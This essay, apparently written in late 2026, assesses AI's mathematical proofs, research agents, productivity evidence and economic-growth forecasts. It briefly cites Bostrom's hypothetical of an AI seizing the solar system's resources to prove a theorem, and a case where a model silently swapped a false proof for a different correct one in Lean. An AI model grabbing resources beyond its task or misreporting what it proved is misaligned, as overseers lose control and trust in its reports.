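An even more famous result followed on 20 November. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about a formula called the *zeta function*. The inputs for which the function equals zero determine how far the number of prime numbers strays from its predicted average. These inputs are complex numbers, which have two parts. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the first part of every one is exactly one-half. If so, the number of primes strays from the average as little as possible.

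Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had found a proof. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in those parts and that his summary of them might make no sense. *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, a post on the blog Off the Kuff, quotes a New York Times report in which the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

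A human mathematician may have reached the same goal at almost the same time. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete draft of a different proof, which he had written without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says that the draft is 900 pages long and that mathematicians are still working through it. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it credible, but he supervised Masullo's doctorate and so isn't a neutral judge. If the proof holds, the problem wasn't beyond human ability, and AI's advantage was speed. Masullo worked on his proof for almost 12 years, while Alpöge wrote of working with Claude for months.

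In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom illustrated how an AI with a harmless goal could be dangerous by imagining one that turns the solar system into computing hardware to help it prove the Riemann hypothesis. The real proof didn't need hardware on that scale, so in this case at least, great mathematical ability came without the dangerous behaviour he imagined.

### Finishing what people started

The same pattern appears in a third Millennium problem. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and mathematicians want a proof that the theory is consistent (that it "exists") and that it predicts no massless particles (the "mass gap"). In October OpenAI announced a proof of existence. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on methods Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten,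 who helped write the official problem, thought that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He knew of no comparable starting point for the mass gap and guessed that a solution was "pretty far off".

On this evidence, AI has been best at completing difficult research programmes that people had begun, or at following a direction a person chose. A sceptic could call this labour rather than invention, but most human research also extends somebody else's method, and the experts who best understood these methods had not managed to finish the work. Witten's guess gives a useful test. The objection would be much weaker if an AI solved the mass gap without a human programme to build on.

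OpenAI's release of 6 October already weakens it a little. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company gave a model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, including solutions to hundreds of open problems or significant progress on them. Nearly all of these came from one agent responding to one prompt, so staff weren't passing ideas from group to group. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. If each group of results corresponded to one problem, the model succeeded on roughly one problem in 11. No mathematician could make progress on hundreds of open problems across so many fields, even given years.

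One of the results concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved at the time. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said it would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", the most prestigious prize in mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

### How the dates from 2016 look now

AI researchers who answered the 2016 survey gave a 50% chance that a machine would match the best entrants in the Putnam competition by about 2050. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in November 2025 that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student scored 90. This is the company's own figure, and the questions had been public for almost a year. But AI solved harder problems in 2026, so the forecast was almost certainly more than 20 years too late.

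The same survey's milestone for research mathematics, forecast for 2059, is harder to assess because it requires a machine to routinely devise and prove theorems fit for top journals. AI can now prove theorems of that quality, and since the October release it is fair to say that OpenAI's unreleased model, at least, does so routinely. That part of the milestone arrived about three decades early. But people supplied the problems, so AI's ability to devise such theorems remains unproven.

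Respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, by about 2050, but AI appears to have done this within three years.

Herbert Simon's 1957 forecast that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem can now also be judged more favorably. Córdoba told Quanta that ten years ago nobody believed in a Navier–Stokes singularity. OpenAI's agents tried to prove both possible answers, so they found out which was true as well as proving it. If that counts as discovery, Simon's forecast came true almost 59 years late.

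### Choosing the question

People chose nearly all of these problems. Clay's advisers picked the Millennium problems, and OpenAI's staff decided to work on them after hearing a rumour. The mathematician Terence Tao calls the Millennium problems "lighthouses" because they attract so many researchers. Much of the credit for a great theorem therefore belongs to whoever saw that the question was worth asking, as Riemann did in 1859.

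A partial exception came before Alpöge's proof, when Anthropic asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed but produced a new result about the zeta function, which two of the company's mathematicians then examined. Nobody had requested that result, but Claude reached it while working on a question that people had set, and mathematicians who fail to prove one thing often prove another along the way.

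Any long proof also involves choosing smaller questions, such as which intermediate result to try next. AI must do this well, since it can finish proofs that take thousands of steps. But nobody has shown an AI starting a new line of research that other mathematicians find worth following. This would take years to establish even for a human, because mathematicians judge how good a question was by what people later do with it.

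The companies have also had little reason to build AI that chooses good questions, because a solution to a famous problem makes headlines, while a new question from a machine would need a lot of explaining. More than two dozen Fields medallists complained in an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, that the industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. So the lack of evidence that AI can choose good questions is only weak evidence that it can't.

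### Checking the answer

Mathematicians have traditionally accepted a proof after experts read it and agreed that it was sound. That is impractical for the Riemann proof, because Alpöge's work with Claude produced more than 250,000 pages. At an hour a page, a mathematician working 2,000 hours a year would take 125 years to read them.

He instead released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in such detail that a computer can check every step. A small program called the *kernel* checks the proofs by applying fixed rules of logic, whereas an AI model works statistically and can produce a convincing argument that is wrong. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

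On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics, and its contributors had written a Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge's proof appeared. The certification rests on four checks:

1. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully examined Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
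2. Dozens of people ran Alpöge's code without errors and got the same file as a result.
3. Two independent tools compared the theorem he had proved with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
4. Several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own proof, relative to standard set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

The first and third checks matter because Lean can confirm a proof of the wrong statement. Andrew Sutherland at MIT published a separate record of the verification. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), he found that all 175,187 files passed and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. On 22 November, Clay's website still listed the problem as unsolved. That listing reflects Clay's procedure more than doubt about the proof, because its rules require publication, a wait of at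 least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

Other recent results have had very different amounts of checking:

| Result | Announced in 2026 | Lean proof | Outside confirmation by late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes singularity with an outside force (OpenAI) | 8 September | Yes | Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" but promised an unhurried review |
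| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI) | 6 October | For many | None reported for the release as a whole |
| Kakeya conjecture, on rotating a thin needle in a small space, for any number of dimensions (OpenAI) | 26 October | Not reported | None reported; experts have the AI's output |
| Disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, on how fast algorithms can solve certain problems (OpenAI) | 26 October | Not reported | None reported; experts have the AI's output |
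| Existence of Yang–Mills theory (OpenAI) | 26 October | Yes | Five outside physicists chosen by OpenAI accepted it on 10 November |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | 20 November | Yes | Lean and Mathlib communities, and Sutherland |
| Navier–Stokes singularity without an outside force (Buckmaster and Alpöge) | 20 November | Necessary data missing | None yet |

The October manuscripts need the most caution because many of the proofs, but not all, have a Lean version. OpenAI has said it will add more, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. People can also check some AI proofs by working through them. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that experts had done this for an AI proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The weaker version only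 requires the zeros to keep a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can lie.

### When the code and the paper disagree

A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the written paper accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave Astra a false proof of a true statement, that *x³ − x² − x + 1* is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, Astra instead used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted it might think that the original argument was sound.

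They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In one step, the paper bounds a function's first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The Lean code needs *m* + 5, so it proves a weaker result, and by a slightly different method. In another step, both the estimate and the argument for it differ.

Bastounis and his colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The mismatch between the written proof and the Lean code matters mainly to people who want to learn from the paper, because they can't rely on Lean to catch errors in the paper's intermediate steps.

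The paper also argues that no general method can guarantee a faithful translation from ordinary language into Lean. Resolving every ambiguity is harder than the *halting problem*, the task of predicting whether any given program will eventually stop, which no program can do in every case. This limit applies to translating every possible text, so people can still check a particular translation carefully, as the Lean community did for the one-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

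### Does anyone have to understand it?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof must be something people can share, follow and gain insight from. By that definition, AI hasn't proved the Riemann hypothesis. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, instead wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things", and that work on the hypothesis could now begin.

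Calegari's distinction is more useful for judging the 2014 prediction. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a correct proof makes them all secure, even if nobody understands it. But mathematicians had expected the hypothesis to be true. They mostly wanted to know why, and hoped for new methods they could use elsewhere. Alpöge hasn't yet provided those. He wrote that his code was "full of garbage" and that most of the argument would prove unnecessary once someone found a simpler route. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already published a draft explanation of the methods, so the gap may not last.

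The Yang–Mills proof is in a worse position. The five physicists confirmed that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponds to the official problem, but said they didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. OpenAI had not released the written proof when the physicists gave their verdict. Until OpenAI releases it, other mathematicians can learn that the theory exists but not much about why.

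### Running experiments

The experimental sciences have no tool like Lean that can easily rule out a model's bad ideas. The Understanding AI article raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

The best-known success in experimental science is DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised tool that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its chemical building blocks. In 2020 it predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratory methods, which could take months or years to find a single shape. DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Demis Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold.

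AlphaFold clearly outperforms people at predicting protein shapes, but it isn't a researcher. DeepMind's scientists chose the problem and designed the system. They trained it on well over 100,000 shapes that experimenters had measured over several decades, and few scientific problems have so many known answers. They could also test it reliably, because a regular competition compares predictions with shapes that laboratories have found but not yet published.

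A general-purpose model like Claude could in principle help with problems that have no such collection of answers. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. The New York Times then asked whether Claude had made the discovery on its own. A research group in Copenhagen told the newspaper it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

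The Copenhagen group's account is compatible with Claude having "helped to discover" the result, but not with Claude having discovered it independently. Measuring Claude's contribution would require knowing what it proposed that wasn't already in the group's findings, and whether those proposals held up in the laboratory. Mathematicians can at least compare the AI's proof with the published work it builds on. In experimental science, the most important knowledge is often unpublished, so it is easier to credit a machine with something people had already told it.

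### Whole research projects

Taking a vague idea to a finished paper is a longer task than solving a problem that someone else has stated precisely. Kirgis and co-authors tested AI agents on the longer task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers weren't public, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training.

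The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A second run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly. The study suggests that the hard part had become deciding what to do and what the results meant, rather than writing code or running experiments on a computer.

Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents fail. The judges had spent months on their own approach and may have been too hard on a different one, though reviewers at the big machine-learning conferences are also hard on human papers and reject most of them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the models the agents used with more capable ones, so the result only reflects what agents could do in mid-2026.

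### AI research on AI

AI research is the field where out-inventing people would matter most for the theory of an intelligence explosion. Most of the figures in this field come from the companies that sell the systems, and outsiders can't check them.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. The company added that people still set its research priorities. Its own data suggest that the intern needs a lot of supervision. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the tasks lasting four to eight hours that agents completed successfully still required a person to intervene. Including the failed tasks would presumably have made the figures look worse. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by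 March 2028.

Anthropic, using a different measure, said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, so Claude is less independent than "leads" suggests. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to rate who was leading. These models might overrate Claude's contribution, but the same bias would have affected February's figure, so the rise is more credible than the 26% figure itself.

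Anthropic also looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of AI development and didn't find one, which is consistent with the 26%. If Claude did its whole share instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would take 74% of the original time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to instantly do half of the work, measured by the time it originally took. The real gain could be larger, because Claude presumably also speeds up some of the work that people lead, or smaller, because Claude's own share takes time and needs supervision.

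## Has AI raised economic output?

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds almost nothing to a country's measured output apart from the spending on computing. Inventions affect the economy once people make, sell or use something different because of them. The 2014 article suggested that AI might help to end disease and poverty, which would be effects of this kind. Such effects should appear first in software, where AI has spread fastest, and later in national statistics.

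### Two measures of productivity

*Labour productivity* is output per hour worked, with output valued at constant prices. *Total factor productivity* (TFP) measures how much an economy produces from its labour and capital together. Economists often write the relationship as:

*Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)*

*Y* is output, *K* is capital such as buildings and computers, *L* is hours worked and *A* is TFP. The exponent α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, roughly a third. Growth in output per hour is therefore approximately TFP growth plus α times growth in capital per hour.

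If companies buy enough computers to raise capital per hour worked by 3%, labour productivity rises by about 1% even if total factor productivity stays the same. Building a data centre also counts as output straight away, before any AI in it has done useful work. A boom in AI investment can therefore raise both GDP and labour productivity, so increases in them don't by themselves show that using AI makes people more productive.

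Faster work on one task may not raise either measure much. Suppose a programmer spends a third of her week writing code, and AI doubles her speed at it. She saves a sixth of the week, so she can finish 20% more work if nothing else holds her up. If programmers earn 2% of the country's wages and all gain as much, the effect is like adding 0.4% to the country's labour. Labour's exponent in the formula is about two-thirds, so national output rises by a little under 0.3%. The increase is smaller if colleagues can't check the extra code, and there is no increase if there is no demand for it.

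### Timing programmers

The most reliable way to find out whether AI saves time is to randomly assign when people can use it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, run for METR. It recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each one.

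Programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut their time by 20%. Economists the researchers consulted had predicted a 39% cut.

Because the programmers had defined the tasks before the coin toss, they couldn't make AI look better by writing longer code or splitting one job into several. But the trial covered only 16 people, who knew their projects unusually well and had to meet high standards. Becker and colleagues warn that AI might still help in other settings. Their more lasting result is that the programmers misjudged whether AI was helping or slowing them down. This is a reason to distrust self-reported gains, including the fourfold productivity increase that Anthropic's engineers reported.

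METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 programmers from the first trial and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out a slowdown of up to 9%.

By then, many programmers didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them admitted to holding back some tasks in case they were randomly assigned to do them without it. One avoided tasks that would take him twenty hours alone but two with AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time, and METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models do speed programmers up, but calls this kind of trial unreliable.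 The 19% slowdown is out of date, but METR has not been able to produce an equally good estimate to replace it.

Survey estimates are much larger. In a survey published in May (METR 2026), respondents estimated that AI had increased the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold by March 2026. The first trial found a slowdown among different people during a period that included March 2025. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

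### One company's target

Company records cover far more work than a trial can, although companies don't assign AI tools at random. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that he wanted to double engineers' productivity within a year. The officer measured productivity in *pull requests*, which are sets of code changes that programmers submit for colleagues to review and add to the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

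The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's change after adopting AI with changes among colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that adoption increased pull requests by 46%. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with practice. AI very probably raised the number of pull requests, but how much of the doubling it caused is uncertain.

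The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. The researchers couldn't measure whether the extra code was worth having.

The increase also had drawbacks. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer. Each reviewer's load doubled, and the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while AI reviewed most pull requests. Developers didn't undo a larger share of their changes afterwards, so there is no sign of a sudden fall in quality, though slower damage might take years to appear.

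Adopting AI was associated with 44% more pull requests in projects started since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. This difference helps reconcile the study with METR's first trial, which used long-established projects. The company encouraged experiments and didn't limit spending on AI, so the researchers treat their result as an upper bound on what a typical company would gain.

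### From code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, to see how much of the extra work developers did with AI reached users. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people could have been using AI without the researchers knowing. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three kinds of tool they studied: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

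| Stage | Amount after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with the *weak-link* theory, in which the slowest stage limits the whole process. How much it limits the process depends on the *elasticity of substitution* (σ), or how easily one input can replace another. They estimate σ at 0.25 for AI's output and human effort, so extra code is a poor substitute for people who review and release it.

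A simplified example shows how much this matters. Let *C* be the amount of code and *H* the human work of turning it into a product. If the two are equally important and both start at 1, finished output is:

*Q = (½C^s + ½H^s)^(1/s)*, where *s* = (σ − 1)/σ

With σ = 0.25, *s* is −3. The table shows how *Q* changes if *H* stays at 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of *C·H*.

| Code | Output at σ = 0.25 | Output at σ = 1 | Output at σ = 2 |
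|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| Unlimited | 1.26 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

At σ = 0.25, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and further increases in code, however large, add at most another five percentage points. AI would have to take over or speed up some of the human work to raise output by more than that.

The researchers examined four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, and found a general increase in new apps since mid-2025. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four, and a growing share of apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or good apps may need longer to find users. App stores also don't include the software that many companies write only for their own staff.

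*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in *Science*, gives a much lower estimate of the effect on coding itself. The researchers trained a program to recognise AI-written code among more than 30 million commits. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this raised developers' quarterly contributions by 3.6%. The 3.6% describes the effect of AI's overall share of the code, whereas the 180% applies to developers who had adopted every kind of tool.

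### Profits and adoption

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Of these, 80% said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. About 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its effect significant. The share of large organisations expanding their use of AI agents beyond trials had risen from 27% to 40%.

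One possible reason is that employees overestimate their gains, as METR's programmers did. Another is the cost of AI, which about a fifth of respondents said had limited their use. Competition could also force companies to pass savings on to customers, in which case AI would raise the economy's output without raising profits. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it records only what people believe about their own organisations. However, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with AI, which is a sign of value that wouldn't show up in app stores.

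The US Census Bureau has better data on how many businesses use AI at all. It sends a survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to a chart of the survey results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, the share averaged 40.7% over the latest six surveys in Willison's chart.

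These figures aren't comparable with earlier ones. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that until November 2025 the survey covered only AI used to produce goods or services, and has since covered AI used in any business function. A company that uses AI only to draft emails now counts as a user.

Estimates of adoption are higher when researchers ask workers instead of firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, while around 41% of individuals said in November that they used generative AI for work. One reason is that AI is more common in large firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses Census Bureau data, puts adoption at 18% of firms, but 32% when it weights them by number of employees. Even among adopters, 57% used AI in three or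 fewer business functions. So even if AI produces large gains at companies that use it thoroughly, there may be too few of them to affect the whole economy.

### National statistics

Labour productivity in American businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). But quarterly figures are erratic. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives a rate of 4.9% for the same quarter of 2025, although productivity rose by only 1.9% over that year. The equivalent yearly rise for 2026 was 2.1%.

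This figure may still rise. RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department has since revised the quarter's annualized GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. If the revision carries over to productivity, it would add perhaps 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points to the yearly figure, because it affects only three months of growth.

The longer trend is more encouraging. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. If productivity had kept growing at the old rate, American workers would now produce about 4.5% less per hour. But AI can't have caused the early part of this improvement, because OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until November 2022. Growth hasn't clearly sped up since then either, and in the last two years it has been slightly below the average for the whole period.

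National data can't show how productivity would have changed without AI. Changes in investment and hiring, and the pandemic's after-effects, could easily hide a contribution from AI of a few tenths of a percentage point a year. A contribution of several points would be much harder to miss, so the figures are good evidence that AI had not transformed the American economy by autumn 2026.

### Small gains or explosive growth?

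Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known low forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of economic activity that AI would affect by its average cost saving:

1. About 20% of work in the American economy consists of tasks that AI could affect.
2. Companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those tasks within ten years, which is 4.6% of the total.
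3. AI would save about 27% of labour costs on these tasks, or 14.4% of their total cost.
4. So TFP would rise by 4.6% × 14.4%, or about 0.66%, over the whole decade.

He thought even this might be too high, because early studies had tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn.

Estimates vary widely with the inputs used. In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other estimates into the same formula and got a median gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's. In September 2025, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, forecast that AI would raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035. Two months later, Anthropic estimated that the models then available could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over a decade if companies adopted them everywhere. Anthropic used Claude, which it sells, to estimate how long tasks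 would take without AI.

The programming studies don't refute Acemoglu's forecast, although a 180% increase in commits sounds far larger than the cost savings in his forecast. Programming is a small part of the economy, and the gain in released software was only 30%. His estimate of how many tasks companies could profitably automate with AI now looks more doubtful, because he made it before agents could do long pieces of work alone.

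However, no choice of inputs in his formula leads to explosive growth. If AI affected every task in the economy and halved its cost, the formula would give a gain of 50% over ten years, or about 4% a year. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the case for growth about ten times faster than today's, or roughly 30% a year. That requires a process which feeds on itself:

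1. AI becomes able to do nearly all the work that people do, including research.
2. Companies can then produce more workers by building more computers, whereas today the number of workers doesn't rise just because output does.
3. The extra workers produce more output, some of which pays for more computers.
4. AI researchers also improve the technology, so each computer produces more.

If a dollar's worth of these machines produced a dollar of output a year, and their owners spent 30% of it on more machines, the number of machines and their output would both grow by 30% a year before allowing for wear, even without new technology. Such growth is impossible when every machine needs a human operator, because the operators soon run out.

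The forecasts therefore differ mainly on whether AI will replace human labour broadly or only in some tasks. If people must still do one essential task that has no substitute, that task limits output however cheap everything else becomes. Demirer and colleagues cite Charles Jones and other economists who apply this argument to AI. Their own estimate of 0.25 suggests that the argument held for software when they collected their data.

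That estimate can't show which tasks people will still do, though. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI had begun to take over the reviewing that other studies treat as the human bottleneck. Physical work and testing medicines in patients are harder to hand over, and regulators may require human approval even where machines could decide. Erdil and Besiroglu considered several such obstacles and concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace labour broadly, but that high confidence in it wasn't justified.

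Acemoglu deliberately left out the possibility that AI would transform science, which he didn't expect to have a large economic effect within ten years. AI's mathematical results in 2026 are stronger evidence that AI could transform science than that it would have a large economic effect in that time, since companies may take many years to turn discoveries into products.

### What interest rates imply

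In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2024), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed using real interest rates (those after inflation) to find out what investors expect from AI. They argued that if people expected AI to cause very rapid growth, these rates would already be high. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save and would rather borrow and spend now. Because every loan needs a lender, rates rise until enough people are willing to save.

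A standard formula expresses this:

*r = ρ + γg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, *g* is the growth they expect in consumption per person, and γ is how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. With ρ = 1% and γ = 1, expected growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives 31%. Even if γ were only 0.5, expected growth of 30% would give a rate of 16%.

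Rapid growth can affect long-term interest rates even if investors expect it to be years away. If they expected growth of 2% for eight years and 30% for the next two, the ten-year average would be 7.6% and the ten-year rate about 8.6%. Fear of extinction would also raise rates, because people have no reason to save money they don't expect to live to spend. The argument therefore applies to both the hopes and the fears in the 2014 article.

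In 2024 and 2025, ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid around 2% a year, and thirty-year ones paid only slightly more. The formula is too rough for an exact growth forecast from these rates, since it gives 3% even for ordinary growth. But an error of one percentage point is tiny compared with the gap between 2% and the 31% it gives for explosive growth. Investors evidently weren't expecting such growth within a decade or two.

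Bond prices may fail to reflect what the best-informed investors expect. An investor who foresees explosive growth can bet on higher interest rates, but might have to wait years for others to agree and could run out of money first. The bet is also unattractive because it pays off when everyone is about to become rich or die, and extra money would be of little use in either case.

The formula also assumes that the people who save share in the growth. If workers expect AI to take their jobs while its owners get rich, they have a reason to save more, which pushes interest rates down. Labour's share of American output was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, The Tribune reports, although it had been falling since long before ChatGPT. Uncertainty about the future also encourages saving. Money might also become more valuable to the rich if AI produced things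 they badly wanted, such as life-extending treatments.

Real interest rates can rise even if investors have not changed their minds about AI. Ten-year real rates rose by about three percentage points between 2021 and 2025, mostly because central banks were fighting inflation. Companies that borrow to build data centres can also push rates up, whether or not the investment pays off.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate AI's effect in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by looking at bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell after the releases and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, that means investors lowered their growth forecasts or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely. Growing belief in explosive growth should have raised yields instead, though the study covers only a few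 releases and other news can move yields in the same weeks.

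## How did the participants' views change?

In 2009 Eric Horvitz co-chaired the panel that reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion. In September 2026 he and 21 co-authors published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which urges governments to prepare for one. Yoshua Bengio, another co-author, had said in 2016 that machines improved themselves only very slowly. Other researchers from the earlier debate have hardly changed their views. Hawking died in March 2018, before language models could do any research.

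### Hinton, Bengio and Russell

Geoffrey Hinton told The New Yorker in 2015 that human-level AI would come no sooner than 2070. In May 2023 he left Google and told The New York Times that he no longer believed such machines were 30 to 50 years away or more, as he once had. He soon estimated that they would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

His main reason is that copies of a model can share knowledge much faster than people, who have to pass it on in words. Because their internal connections are identical, a thousand copies can each read different documents and then combine what they have learned. He also points out that a language model knows far more facts than any person, even though it has perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain, and he suspects that its method of learning is better. This second argument is weaker, because a model needs vastly more text than a person ever reads, and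 knowing many facts is different from discovering new ones.

Hinton's expertise hasn't made him a reliable forecaster. In 2016 he said it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and that hospitals should stop training them. Hospitals still train them ten years later, and he has since said he was wrong about the timing. His late 2024 estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 30 years is also a personal judgement.

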